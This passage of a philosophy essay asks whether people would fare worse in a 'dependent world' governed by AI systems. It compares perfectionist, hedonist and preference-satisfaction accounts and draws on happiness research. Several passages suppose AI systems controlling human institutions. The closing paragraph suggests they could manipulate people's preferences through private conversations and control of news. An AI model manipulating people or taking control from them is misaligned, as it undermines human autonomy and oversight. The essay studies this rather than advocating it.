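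*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) responds to the author's colleague Gregory Conti, who fears that AI will destroy the opportunities for achievement through which people develop their abilities. The essay argues that solving a problem raises new questions, and that AI may inspire ambitious people to go further. This is a good reply as long as people can answer some of the new questions, but it offers little comfort if AI systems answer those first too.

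### When a machine could do it better

Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) starts from effort instead of complexity. Bradford (2016), summarizing the book in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. The product may be worthless in itself, as being on top of Everest is. But the process has to be difficult, so somebody who takes a helicopter to the summit has achieved hardly anything. Difficulty depends on the person. For example, tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people.

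The competence condition rules out lucky accidents and confused efforts. Von Kriegstein (2016) explains in *Review of Gwen Bradford* that the person needs enough justified true beliefs about how her actions bring about the result, and that beliefs covering more of the causal chain count for more.

Bradford explains the value of achievement by adding the will to the capacities that perfectionists usually recognise. Effort exercises the will and competence exercises reason. According to von Kriegstein, she also finds some value in a single process uniting the two.

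Suppose a translator spends three years on a long novel that an AI system could translate better in a minute. Her work takes as much effort as it would have in 1950, and she knows how she got from each sentence of the original to her own. On Bradford's account, it is as much of an achievement as it would have been then, just as the invention of the helicopter didn't make Everest any easier to climb on foot. If she lets the system translate the book and touches up a few lines, most of the effort disappears, and so does most of the competence, since she doesn't know how the system arrived at its sentences.

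The machine makes the translator's achievement less valuable even though she refuses to use it. Bradford allows that a valuable product makes an achievement more valuable, and her translation now adds less for readers. In 1950 they would have had no other translation, whereas now they would have a better one without her.

She may also wonder why she should bother. Bradford raises the same question about washing clothes on a washboard, which is difficult and therefore an achievement, though hardly anyone has reason to do it. Part of her answer is that people have more valuable achievements to pursue, such as a successful career or raising a family. In the dependent world careers no longer compete for people's time, so people have slightly more reason to use the washboard. Bradford also points to people who bake bread or brew beer when they could easily get better. People's leisure choices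 are evidence of what they think is worth doing for its own sake, and they often choose difficult things.

People may find it hard to choose the difficult way when the easy way is always available. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), a study of students learning to program, one student expected to feel less accomplished after relying on AI entirely, but just as accomplished after using it a little. Another recognised that working alone would build more real competence, yet felt too dependent on AI to do it. These are remarks by individual students, and a hedonist can also count a feeling of accomplishment. The second student's difficulty is more worrying for a perfectionist, because people who stop exercising a capacity may become unable to take it up again.

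Ranjit, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* that the tasks workers associate with a sense of agency or happiness may be disproportionately exposed to AI. Exposure doesn't mean that AI has replaced anyone, but it is a reason not to assume that machines will take only the drudgery.

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call the lost chances "achievement gaps". *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2024) replies that automation can create achievements at work as well as remove them, and that the problem for workers who become subservient to AI is a lack of autonomy. A nurse who carries out an AI system's difficult instructions all day, and understands them, may achieve a good deal by Bradford's standard. But her day lacks self-direction, in which a person forms her own life goals as well as reaching them. Hurka suggests that a perfectionist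 may treat self-direction as an aspect of achievement.

### Games and chosen difficulty

If difficulty is good in itself, people can create it for themselves. Suits (1978), in *The Grasshopper*, defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules that forbid her to carry it there, because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would rather have the machine. He would be playing one if he could have the machine for free and still chose the scythe for the challenge.

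Suits imagined a utopia in which people have everything they need without working for it, and argued that they would spend their lives playing games. One of these people builds houses by carpentry, although he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. People in the dependent world have much the same opportunity to exercise skill.

In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas separately explain why games are worth playing. Hurka finds two goods in them. The first is difficulty, which in good games usually comes from long sequences of varied and precise steps, which rank highly in his model. The second is the love of that difficulty among people who play for the game's own sake, because loving a good thing for what makes it good is itself good. Tasioulas replies that the main good in games is play, not achievement. *Games and the Good Life* criticizes both views, but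 on either view people in the dependent world could have what is good about games.

Human achievement can keep its value even when machines play better. Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol retired from professional play and blamed programs such as AlphaGo for sapping his will to compete at a high level. Beating human opponents was as hard as ever, so Bradford and Hurka would value his victories no less. But if he had wanted to be the best player in the world, and not just the best human player, AI had put that out of reach.

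### Danaher and Bostrom on lives without necessary work

Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) uses Suits's idea to defend a future without work. He argues that paid work is mostly bad for people and that they should welcome its automation, but he worries that automation will also cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. As a remedy, he considers a "cyborg utopia", in which people merge with machines to keep up with them, but he prefers a "virtual utopia", in which they stop trying to run the world and devote themselves to games and to communities of their own design. He thinks this leaves room for skill, achievement, friendship and virtue, since a player can, for example, be truly generous to a beginner.

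Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a "solved world", where technology can do anything that people do for the sake of a result. Many leisure activities then lose their point along with work, since nobody has to exercise to stay healthy or study to acquire knowledge. Bostrom's answer includes artificial purposes, goals that people adopt partly because pursuing them is worthwhile. People can define these goals so that only their own effort counts. He also looks to purposes that come from other people and from traditions. For example, a daughter may want her father to make her birthday cake himself, and a machine can't do that for him.

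The philosopher Christopher Yorke has raised an objection that challenges any such plan. As Danaher explains on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Suits said that people should start devising the games of utopia now but never made clear what those games would be like, and Yorke concludes that the utopia isn't intelligible. This is a fair complaint about a utopia whose games must prevent boredom for ever. It is less serious for people with ordinary lifespans, who already have chess, football, mountain climbing and the cello.

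### What the players can't affect

A more serious problem is that nothing outside a game depends on how well people play it. Hurka compares a political struggle that frees a nation with a chess tournament that is equally complex and difficult to win. The struggle has better effects, but he thinks it is also a better activity in itself, because achieving something good is worth more than achieving something trivial. He would admire Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov for this reason. If people could produce food and cure diseases by pushing a button, they could still go through the steps of farming or medicine, but they would miss the good of actually feeding or curing anybody.

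Hurka doesn't think this makes such a world worse overall. A perfect world also has no room for compassion towards real pain, and few people would bring back pain to make room for it. The self-governing world may need doctors no more than the dependent one does, but its citizens still decide what the laws will be. Governing is difficult and its results matter to many people, while a debating society in the dependent world can imitate it only as a game.

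In the dependent world, some things outside games still need people, since children want their own parents and friends want each other. *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that AI may encroach even on parenting and caregiving. AI could do much of the practical work, but a child who wants her father's attention can only get it from him.

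Players in the dependent world also don't control the conditions of play. They choose the rules of their games, and a chess federation can govern itself, but AI systems decide whether there is a hall to play in and whether the federation may keep meeting. Hurka's two measures don't capture this, since a prisoner who becomes a chess master has pursued goals as intricate as a free player's. A perfectionist can say that the prisoner's achievement is worth less only by counting self-direction as a good, and even that may not be enough, because the prisoner directed his own chess.

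Suits's definition suggests another loss. A woman who joins a debating society because she can't take part in real politics, which she would much prefer, is like the farmer who can't afford a harvester. She faces the difficulty but doesn't love it for its own sake, so she gets only one of the two goods that Hurka finds in games. Her grandchildren, who never expected to govern anything, might love the difficulty for its own sake and so get both.

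### Whether human nature is a guide

People are by nature deceitful and cruel as well as rational, and it would be absurd to conclude that cruelty is good for them. Bradford's test excludes cruelty because, according to von Kriegstein, it counts a capacity only if nearly everyone almost inevitably exercises it and its exercise seems worthwhile. But the second condition relies on a judgement about what is worthwhile, which human nature was supposed to explain. A perfectionist who uses this test is closer to a list theorist than she appears, although she can still offer some account of what the goods on her list have in common.

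The appeal to human nature does have some force. *Prudential Perfectionism* observes that frisky play and catching birds are good for a cat, while success at projects and valued relationships are good for its owner, and that the obvious explanation is that they are different kinds of creature. This supports the broad claim that what is good for us depends on what we are, but it doesn't establish how much more a political career is worth than a boat.

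*Artificial achievements* (2023) argues that AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol meets Bradford's conditions for an achievement. This is awkward for an account that explains the value of achievements by human capacities, because if the victory was valuable, its value can't depend on the achiever being human. A perfectionist could reply that the victory was an achievement but lacked the value that human achievements have. The dispute makes little difference for the people in the dependent world, because a machine's achievements aren't part of how their lives go.

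An objection about success matters more here. von Kriegstein (2024) argues that one form of perfectionism isn't sensitive enough to the difference between success and failure, although both knowledge and achievement require success. A scientist whose theory turns out false may have reasoned as well as one whose theory is true. If only the exercise of capacities matters, the woman with the river campaign loses nothing when AI systems ignore her, as long as she keeps campaigning. A perfectionist who counts her failure as a loss must also value success, and it isn't obvious that human nature explains why success matters. Perfectionism therefore gives weaker support than it first seems to for the value of having a causal part in what happens.

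### Less able people

Perfectionism also seems to imply that the lives of less able people go worse. Hurka's measures favour complex goals, and somebody with a severe learning disability may never reach one. Bradford's account avoids much of this problem by measuring effort, so a child who struggles to swim a mile achieves as much as Michael Phelps does in winning an Olympic gold medal, if the effort is the same.

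On Bradford's effort-based view of achievement, skill stops mattering. Von Kriegstein objects that Phelps has plainly achieved more in swimming than any child. Hurka raises the same objection about a virtuoso violinist in Bradford's book who plays a very difficult piece without effort. Bradford's view implies that he achieves nothing by playing it and would do better to give up the violin and struggle with something new. Hurka grants that effortful success may have value of its own, and a perfectionist who counts both complexity and effort can say that Phelps and the child each did something worthwhile.

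That still leaves some lives lower on the scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that different people may do best by developing different sides of human nature, so a man who is poor at abstract reasoning may excel as an athlete or artist. Hurka also treats achievement as one good among several, and a person who achieves little can have much pleasure. Ranking how well people's lives go is different from ranking how much the people matter, and a planner could use the first ranking to give more help to those at the bottom. The objection still troubles people who reject even the first ranking.

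By the same measures, people would not all lose equally in the dependent world. On Hurka's view, those who would otherwise have pursued the most far-reaching aims would lose the most. He thinks an assembly-line worker's repetitive movements have little worth in themselves, however many the worker makes in a day. A worker who left the line for a comfortable life and took up boat-building could do better by perfectionist standards than he does now. But he would have had the same chance in the self-governing world, along with a say in how it was run.

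## The hedonist replies

A hedonist can agree that the river campaigner has less autonomy, achieves less and exercises fewer of her capacities in the dependent world, and still deny that her life goes worse, as long as it feels as good as before. Hedonists value more than bodily pleasures. Heathwood (2013), in *Hedonism*, lists falling in love, solving a problem and studying philosophy among the pleasures they value, along with eating chocolate.

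### Accepting the verdict

The simplest reply is to accept what hedonism implies and set the control discount at zero. According to Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), most hedonists answer Nozick in the same way. They grant that life in the machine would be best for us, then try to explain why it seems otherwise, for example by appealing to status quo bias.

Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) points out that we judge lives by several standards at once. A life can be moral or immoral, attractive or ugly, and worthy or unworthy of a human being, as well as good or bad for the person living it. Nozick could set aside moral worries by letting everyone plug in, but Silverstein doubts that anyone can design a case that excludes the other standards. Someone who recoils from the comfortable, powerless humanity of the dependent world may be reacting to its lack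 of dignity, but undignified lives can still go very well for the people who live them.

This weakens the reaction but doesn't overturn it. Griffin, whose list of goods includes autonomous living, says he prefers contact with reality because it would make his life better, not because it would be nobler. Silverstein answers that Griffin gives no argument and may not be able to tell which reason is his. The same doubt applies to a hedonist who judges that contented people in the dependent world lack nothing, since she is no better able to tell which standard she is using.

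Bramble also has a positive argument, which starts from the experience requirement, the principle that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it changes what her experiences are like. He argues that if something could benefit her without changing her experiences, it could also benefit her after her death, but that nothing can benefit the dead. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson died with their work almost unappreciated, and their enormous posthumous fame hasn't made their lives any less unfortunate.

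Anyone who thinks the success of Sanaa's vaccine made her life better after she died will reject the claim that nothing can benefit the dead. Bramble's argument is also much weaker against autonomy than against fame and success. People can become famous after they die, but they can't run a household or vote. Someone who thinks directing one's own life is good in itself can therefore explain why it benefits only the living, whether or not it changes how they feel.

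Heathwood suggests a test that looks more favourable to hedonism, which is to imagine a person who has freedom, friendship and knowledge but enjoys none of them. It is hard to believe that these goods benefit her, which is some evidence that enjoyment is what matters. But the test shows at most that the goods are worth nothing without enjoyment. A hedonist also needs to show that enjoyment is worth as much without the goods as with them, because people in the dependent world enjoy their lives but lack control.

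### Where the wish for control comes from

Silverstein's main argument relies on an account of how desires form, which he takes from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. When an activity makes us happy, our desire for it grows stronger, and when it makes us unhappy, the desire fades. After enough repetition, we want the activity for its own sake. Silverstein's example is his own interest in philosophy, which began because philosophy made him happy but would now last for some time even if it stopped doing so.

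Silverstein adds the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who aim only at their own happiness tend to miss it. Experience therefore discourages us from pursuing happiness directly and strengthens our desire for things that usually bring it, such as friendship and autonomy. We end up wanting these things more than happiness, although we came to want them because they made us happy.

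On this account, people want contact with reality because they have repeatedly found that deception ends in suffering. The wish for control could have a similar origin. A child who can't make herself heard goes without things she needs, and adults who depend on a landlord or an employer often suffer for it. The wish is a good guide in a world that usually treats powerless people badly, but it would mislead people in one that treated them well. Silverstein quotes the philosopher R. M. Hare's remark that our intuitions "are designed to deal with ordinary cases". The remark comes from an essay on slavery, a case closer to the dependent world than the tank is.

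Silverstein argues that refusing the machine is no evidence against hedonism, because a hedonist can explain the refusal. He also draws the bolder conclusion that the refusal supports hedonism. All our desires lead back to happiness, he argues, and hedonism is the only theory of well-being that explains why.

The bold conclusion depends on the strong claim that happiness is the source of every desire. In a footnote, Silverstein calls this the most controversial part of Brandt's psychology and says his own arguments need only the weaker claim that happiness is a large part of the explanation for our desires. The weaker claim may be enough for the modest conclusion but isn't enough for the bold one, because if some desires have another source, there is no universal pattern for hedonism to explain.

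The wish for control may well be one of the exceptions. Toddlers insist on feeding themselves even when a parent would do it faster and with less mess, which looks more like an inborn drive than a lesson from experience. A hedonist can say that the toddler enjoys it, but perhaps she enjoys it because she already wanted to do it herself. Even if desire and happiness were always linked, people might enjoy running their own lives because it is good for them, as they enjoy water when they are thirsty.

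Knowing where a desire came from doesn't settle what is good about its object. A girl may come to love mathematics because her father praised her for it, but it doesn't follow that mathematics is good only for winning praise. Still, Silverstein shows that a widespread wish for control is, by itself, only weak evidence that control is good for people.

### Amending the theory

Some hedonists change the theory to fit more of our reactions. John Stuart Mill ranked the pleasures of the intellect, the feelings and the imagination above sensory pleasures of equal strength and duration. Heathwood also describes two versions by the philosopher Fred Feldman, one in which the value of a pleasure depends on whether the thing that pleases the person is true, and another in which it depends on whether that thing deserves to please anyone.

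Adjusting the value of pleasures for truth answers the case of Kagan's deceived businessman, who is pleased about a love that doesn't exist, but it makes almost no difference to the value of the dependent world. People there who know how it works are pleased about real friends, real gardens and real concerts, so their pleasures keep their full value. Only pride in a vote that settled nothing would count for less.

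Adjusting pleasures for their worth can make a large difference. Suppose a woman gets eight units of pleasure a day in either world. In the self-governing world, three come from helping to run her town and five from friends, music and food. In the dependent world, all eight come from friends, music and food. If pleasure in governing counts double, her day is worth 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 in the self-governing world and 8 in the dependent one, a loss of 27%. If it counts one and a half times as much as other pleasures, the loss is 16%, and if it counts the same, there is no loss.

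The whole loss comes from the extra weight on governing, and we can't derive the size of that weight from facts about pleasure. Somebody has to judge that governing a town is worthier than listening to a concert, which is the kind of judgement list theorists make. The amended theory still differs from an objective list in one way, because a woman who never enjoyed governing loses nothing when she stops.

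Whether such a theory is still hedonism is disputed. Heathwood reports that critics have thought Mill's view inconsistent with hedonism, and that Feldman's versions raise the same question. *Reviving Hedonism* (Fanciullo 2020) develops two theories. On the first, the objective worth of what people enjoy affects how much good the enjoyment does them. On the second, enjoyment alone makes a life go well, and our sense of what is good for us follows whatever has reliably brought us enjoyment. Fanciullo says only the second is entirely faithful to hedonism. It would explain why a woman who has always enjoyed running her own affairs thinks that control is good for her, and why her granddaughter, who has never had such control, might not. But it gives control no value of its own.

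Bramble counts only pleasure and pain but changes how they add up. On his view, a pleasure that feels no different from earlier ones adds nothing in itself to a person's life as a whole, though it may refresh her for other things. Bodily pleasures soon become repetitive, while love, learning and art keep giving new ones. He thinks this is still hedonism because it respects the experience requirement. Losing control would then deprive a person of whatever kinds of pleasure only control can give, such as the satisfaction of settling a dispute that had divided her town. But she needs to feel such a pleasure only a few times for it to count, and the music, travel and tutors of the dependent world would give her many new pleasures, so her life might well be better overall.

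His view of love is more worrying for the dependent world. He thinks you can get the full pleasures of love only from somebody who really loves you, because people who are acting will get small things wrong for years, and you will miss something without knowing what. If he is right, people who replace their friends with AI companions may lose a great deal of pleasure without noticing. But he concedes that plugging in would be best if the machine could work out exactly the right behaviour, and he would presumably have to say the same of AI companions that could.

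Richard Kraut's *Oysters and Experience Machines* (2017) defends what he calls experientialism, the view that well-being consists of many goods, all of them experiences, and that pleasure is only one element of a good experience. Someone standing in front of a great painting may be puzzled, moved and uncertain as well as pleased, and all of this contributes to how good the experience is. Kraut rejects hedonism, so his theory belongs with the non-hedonist mental-state theories.

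Kraut imagines a three-year-old who keeps asking the experience machine for two more years of chocolate cake. Her life is poor, but so is the life of a child who eats real cake all day without getting sick. He concludes that her life is poor because her experience is so narrow, not because it is an illusion.

Kraut also considers a reading of Nozick, very close to the dependent world, on which the target is the passive life, in which a person has thoughts and feelings as rich as she likes but no effect on anything real. Kraut replies that somebody absorbed in novels is in the same position, because she can't change what happens to Madame Bovary, and only a philistine would say that her life has little value for her. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a passive life is nearly worthless, but not to the milder claim that having some effect on the world would make her life better still.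 Few great readers do nothing but read, and one who can also teach, vote or write seems better off than one who can't.

Experientialism does allow for some loss in the dependent world. Kraut counts the awareness of choosing, planning and hoping among the things that make our inner lives rich, and someone who knows that her plans for the town will come to nothing will probably stop making them. But a convincing illusion of control would restore all of these experiences. Kraut also suggests that if some goods are not experiences, any amount of them may be worth less than a sufficient amount of good experience. A planner who agreed would still choose the self-governing world if both worlds felt the same, but she would never give up people's rich inner lives to get it.

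### How comfort without choice feels

Under all these replies, control can still matter as a means, because losing it may hurt. If it hurts enough, a hedonist will want to avoid the dependent world as much as any list theorist does. The best available evidence on how much it hurts is in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review by Stephanie Chan and three colleagues at Google DeepMind.

Unemployed people's moods hold up better than their satisfaction with life, perhaps because many people don't enjoy working and the unemployed can spend those hours on leisure. A hedonist who thinks pleasure is a kind of feeling should count the moods, which show little loss. But if pleasure includes being pleased about something, as Feldman thinks, someone who is displeased with how his life is going is worse off in a way that his moods don't show.

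Bramble gives a reason to be careful with reports of mood as well. He quotes the philosopher Daniel Haybron's example of a whining refrigerator that gives people headaches, though they notice the noise only when it stops. Powerlessness might likewise make people feel worse than they say, but nobody has shown that it does.

Lack of money causes part of the harm of unemployment. A study of unemployed Australians found that financial strain was the best predictor of how they were doing, though losing status, a daily routine and a shared purpose also mattered. Lack of money doesn't seem to explain all of the harm, since in Denmark, which has a generous welfare system, workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed had a death rate 79% higher that year and 11% higher 20 years later. If losing control had similar effects, even a consumption-based score would fall.

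Retired people also live without work, and most do well. In large American surveys, more than 90% say they are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people into retirement found that happiness changed little for about 70%, dipped and then recovered for 25%, and rose steadily for 5%. It included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, so it may have missed some who did badly. Between 20% and 30% of retired people feel they were forced to stop working, and they have worse physical and mental health than those who chose to stop, even after researchers adjust for income and earlier health.

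Choice seems to matter just as much to mothers. In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job did worst, worse even than mothers who worked because they needed the money and would have preferred to be at home.

Financial dependence on a spouse has its own problems. Husbands who depend entirely on their wives' earnings report more psychological discomfort than those who earn about as much as their wives. Women with their own incomes are more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but no more likely to leave happy ones. When couples over 50 divorce, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, largely because many of the women had given up paid work to raise children. A dependent person may therefore feel fine for decades and discover what she has lost only when the marriage ends.

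Lottery winners have both material comfort and a choice about whether to work. In studies with average prizes from just under $400,000 to $7.2 million, between 85% and 89% of winners kept working. Many Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave or work shorter hours. This shows that people want to keep some work when they could stop, but not that they would feel worse without it.

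If these groups are a fair guide, people who lost control against their will would have nearly normal moods but be less satisfied with their lives, while people who gave it up willingly would hardly suffer. Several findings suggest the loss would be smaller if everybody were dependent. Unemployment hurts less when a person's partner or many people in the region are also out of work. In Germany, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% at the age when people can retire early. Apparently much of the pain of unemployment comes from being jobless when others expect you to work.

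However, the people in these studies have lost much less than people in the dependent world would. Retired people can vote, lottery winners can resign, and most of the jobless can hope for another job. Citizens of the Gulf states come closer to that dependence, and those with government jobs say they are happier than those in private firms. But after oil prices fell, their governments cut subsidies and often repressed people who objected. Chan and colleagues also warn that nearly all their evidence comes from modern industrial societies, where people grow up believing they ought to work.

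The evidence does not directly cover people born into dependence. A hedonist could reasonably expect a real loss for the first generation and a much smaller one for their grandchildren. She could also hope to reduce the loss with little effort, since one or two hours of volunteering a week are enough to bring measurable benefits among older people.

### Measuring feeling instead of spending

Even hedonists who set the control discount at zero have no reason to defend a consumption-based score, because they would measure how people feel and use consumption only as far as it predicts feeling.

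Consumption does predict happiness fairly well. In *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), Matthew Killingsworth analysed 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults. Both momentary feelings and life satisfaction rose linearly with the logarithm of income, and neither levelled off above $75,000 a year. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton had found in 2010 that happiness stops rising somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000. Kahneman and Killingsworth later reanalysed the evidence together and found that happiness keeps rising up to at least $500,000 (BNN Bloomberg, *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds*, 2024), except among the least happy 15% to 20% of people, for whom it levels off (Nautilus, *Does More Money Make Us Happier*).

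In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth compared 33,269 Americans with two groups of very wealthy people, one of 49 and one of 2,129. On a seven-point scale of life satisfaction, people worth millions or billions averaged between 5.5 and 6. People earning about $100,000 a year averaged about 4.6, and people earning about $15,000 averaged just above 4. Killingsworth published the paper himself, without a journal's review. He said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires* that if there is a point where more money stops making a difference, it is probably much higher than researchers used to think.

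These results fit the log version of u(c) better than the version with γ = 2, because each doubling of income goes with about the same gain in satisfaction. Between $15,000 and $100,000, that gain is roughly 0.2 points. If the pattern held for a 55-fold rise in consumption, which is nearly six doublings, average satisfaction would rise from 4.6 to about 5.8.

The two worlds might not both get this gain. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that losing control lowered satisfaction by half a point. The dependent world would then average 5.3, and its people would need more than five times as much consumption to be as satisfied as people in the self-governing world. A consumption-based score would still rank the two worlds as equal. A satisfaction scale also has no point that stands for death, so a hedonist couldn't use it alone to weigh either world against extinction.

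The link between income and happiness also comes from a world where richer people usually have more control. The economist Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, finds a correlation of roughly 80% between countries' average life satisfaction and the logarithm of national income, and lists greater freedom among the things that tend to come with wealth. Some of the happiness that seems to come from spending may instead come from freedom.

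Spending and happiness have already moved in different directions in the United States. Americans have grown richer since the early 1990s, yet fewer call themselves "very happy" and more say they are "not too happy", as a share of the population. Stevenson thinks this may be partly because the rich received most of the gains and partly because people have become lonelier. Time spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020.

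For someone who accepts Kraut's experientialism, consumption is an even poorer guide to well-being. Stevenson reports that a country's average income has little connection with whether its people feel proud of something, do something interesting or are bored. In a survey of 132 countries, people in poor nations were more likely than those in rich ones to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning, though the difference disappears after accounting for religion. When the Japanese government began asking people in 2024 about *ikigai*, the sense that life is worth living, it found only a weak link with income but a much stronger one with volunteering and community activities. People in the dependent world would have plenty of time for both, but nobody knows whether volunteering would feel as worthwhile if machines could do all the work better.

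## The preference-satisfaction replies

When modern economists write u(c), they usually mean a function that represents preferences, not a feeling. If a person would choose one option over another, the function gives the first option a higher number. On this view, an economist can treat the experience machine and the dependent world as a modelling problem.

### The economist's reply

People who refuse the machine prefer reality to a pleasant illusion, and people who would hate to live in the dependent world prefer to run their own affairs. A function that represents their preferences must therefore include control as well as consumption. On this diagnosis, Jones should have written u(c, a) instead of u(c), where a is the amount of control a person has, and this correction requires no theory of what is objectively good for people.

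The economist can keep the earlier formula w = u(c) + k · a but interprets k differently. A list theorist takes k to be what a unit of control is worth to a person, whatever she thinks of it. The economist takes k to be how much she wants that control, and the evidence for k is what she would give up to keep it.

The reply explains what is wrong with Nozick's result machine without appealing to illusion. A woman may want her town to have good laws and also want to help make them. An AI system that passes the laws she would have voted for satisfies the first desire but frustrates the second. The reply also leaves the size of k to the people who would lose control, so the economist avoids most of the complaints about paternalism that list theorists face.

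Economists have some evidence that people want control for more than the happiness it brings. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) put imaginary choices to 2,699 people. The participants were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and Cornell University students. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep and one that paid $140,000 and left time for six. In 83% of cases, people said they would choose the option they thought would make them happier. The mismatches were systematic, and the considerations that best explained them were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status.

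So control helps to predict what people choose even after allowing for expected happiness, which is what the economist needs. The support is modest, because expected happiness was by far the best single predictor, the choices were hypothetical, and the scenarios concerned decisions such as which job to take, not who should run the country. Respondents were also more likely to choose the option with more money than to predict that it would make them happier. Since money weighs more in choices than in expected happiness, a modeller who priced control from happiness surveys might get a higher figure than one who priced it from choices.

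The economist also can't use the experience machine to prove her own theory. Baber (2008) argues in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed* that the thought experiment presupposes the preference-satisfaction theory, since only somebody who already holds it should accept the terms of the experiment. If so, people's answers can't support that theory or refute any other. This objection applies to arguments that start from what people would choose, but it has less force against a direct comparison of Molly's life with Polly's, where nobody chooses anything.

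### Which desires count

A preference-satisfaction theory can't plausibly count every desire a person has. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, collects examples from Shelly Kagan and Derek Parfit. Kagan imagines a lover of prime numbers who hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. If it is, his desire is satisfied, but it is absurd to think that his life goes better. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger recovers long after they have lost touch, and it's hard to see how this benefits Parfit.

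Many political desires also extend beyond a person's own life. Someone may want her country to be governing itself three hundred years from now, and it's unclear whether she is worse off today if it won't be. Parfit's remedy was to count only desires about one's own life, though he admitted that it may be unclear which desires this excludes. A desire to run one's own household plainly counts, but a desire for one's people to govern themselves is a borderline case. This fits the earlier finding that collective self-government has the weakest claim to be part of well-being.

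Heathwood thinks Parfit's limit is a mistake, because many desires that aren't about our own lives matter too. He would count a satisfied desire only if the person is aware that it is satisfied, and he ends with a theory on which well-being consists in believing that one is getting what one wants. He argues that pleasure consists in the same belief, so the best version of hedonism and the best version of the preference-satisfaction theory are the same theory. But the economist can't use this theory to object to the machine, because Polly believes she is getting everything she wants, and so does a voter in the dependent world who wrongly thinks that her vote still counts. To find anything missing in either life, the economist has to require that the world actually match the desire, and accept a vague boundary between the desires that count and those that don't.

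### People who would plug in

Surveys on Nozick's machine found that some people want to plug in. Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is a serious problem for the preference-satisfaction theory too. One of their two objections closely resembles the familiar one against hedonism. If a person's strongest desires are for a certain kind of experience and she doesn't care whether it is real, the theory implies that the machine is the best place for her.

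Bramble makes the same point. He writes that when we meet somebody who would welcome the machine, we tend to think she is making a mistake, and not simply because she has misunderstood her own preferences. He himself finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best for a person, yet he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. If he is right about himself, his desires can't explain his intuition.

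The economist can answer that there is no mistake here. An adult who knows what the machine is, wants it and gets it has done well by her own standards, and our feeling that she is missing something may only show that we want other things. This answer is respectable, but it narrows the original reply, because control now matters only to those who want it. So k varies from person to person and is zero for some. A critic of consumption-based scores could accept this if most people want control and go on wanting it.

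In the other objection, Lowe and Stenberg ask whether someone who accepts the theory should want to form a desire to plug in. Suppose a woman wants to write a great novel and will probably fail. If she could bring herself to want only the experience of writing one, the machine would be certain to satisfy her. If, as the theory holds, her life goes well to the extent that her desires are satisfied, she seems to have a good reason to change what she wants. People in the dependent world would have a similar reason to stop wanting control, since they can't have it.

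### Desires that shrink to fit

Most people who stop wanting what they can't have never decide to stop. In "Sour Grapes", a chapter in *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (edited by Sen and Williams, 1982), the social theorist Jon Elster calls this process adaptive preference formation. The title comes from Aesop's fable about a fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Wanting many things one can't have is hard to live with, and something like a drive relieves the strain by making the person value out-of-reach things less, without their noticing.

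Not every change of mind after a change of circumstances is of this kind, and Elster spends much of the chapter on how to tell the difference. Suppose a farm labourer who would rather stay in the countryside than earn more in the city moves anyway, and comes to prefer the city. He may have learned something about city life, or just got used to it. Elster's test is to send him back. If he comes to prefer the countryside again, he had only adapted, because what a person learns doesn't normally vanish when he goes home. Elster says the test is imperfect, since an addiction may also survive the return, and people can sometimes unlearn things.

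Nobody could run this test in the dependent world, because people there can't take control back. A woman there might once have cared a lot about politics but, twenty years after the change, no longer care. To find out whether she had learned that politics was overrated, we would have to return her to a self-governing country and see whether she minded losing self-government again.

People can also reshape their desires on purpose, as the Stoics recommended. Elster thinks that a person who consciously trains herself to want only what she can get may be called free, whereas someone whose wants have shrunk without her noticing may not. Adaptation also usually lowers a person's opinion of what she can't have, and it goes too far, leaving her meeker than her situation requires, while deliberate training aims to raise her opinion of what she can have. A first generation in the dependent world that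 openly resolved to care less about government and more about music would have a better claim to be content than one that drifted into indifference. But Elster admits that he can't supply the general criterion a planner would need for telling autonomous desires from the rest.

Manipulation is another possibility. Following the historian Paul Veyne, Elster doubts that rulers can deliberately make their subjects content. Subjects adapt because they would find permanent frustration intolerable, not because their contentment is useful to rulers. Veyne was writing about the ancient world, where rulers could not talk privately with every subject every day. In the dependent world AI systems can, and they also make most of the stories and news.

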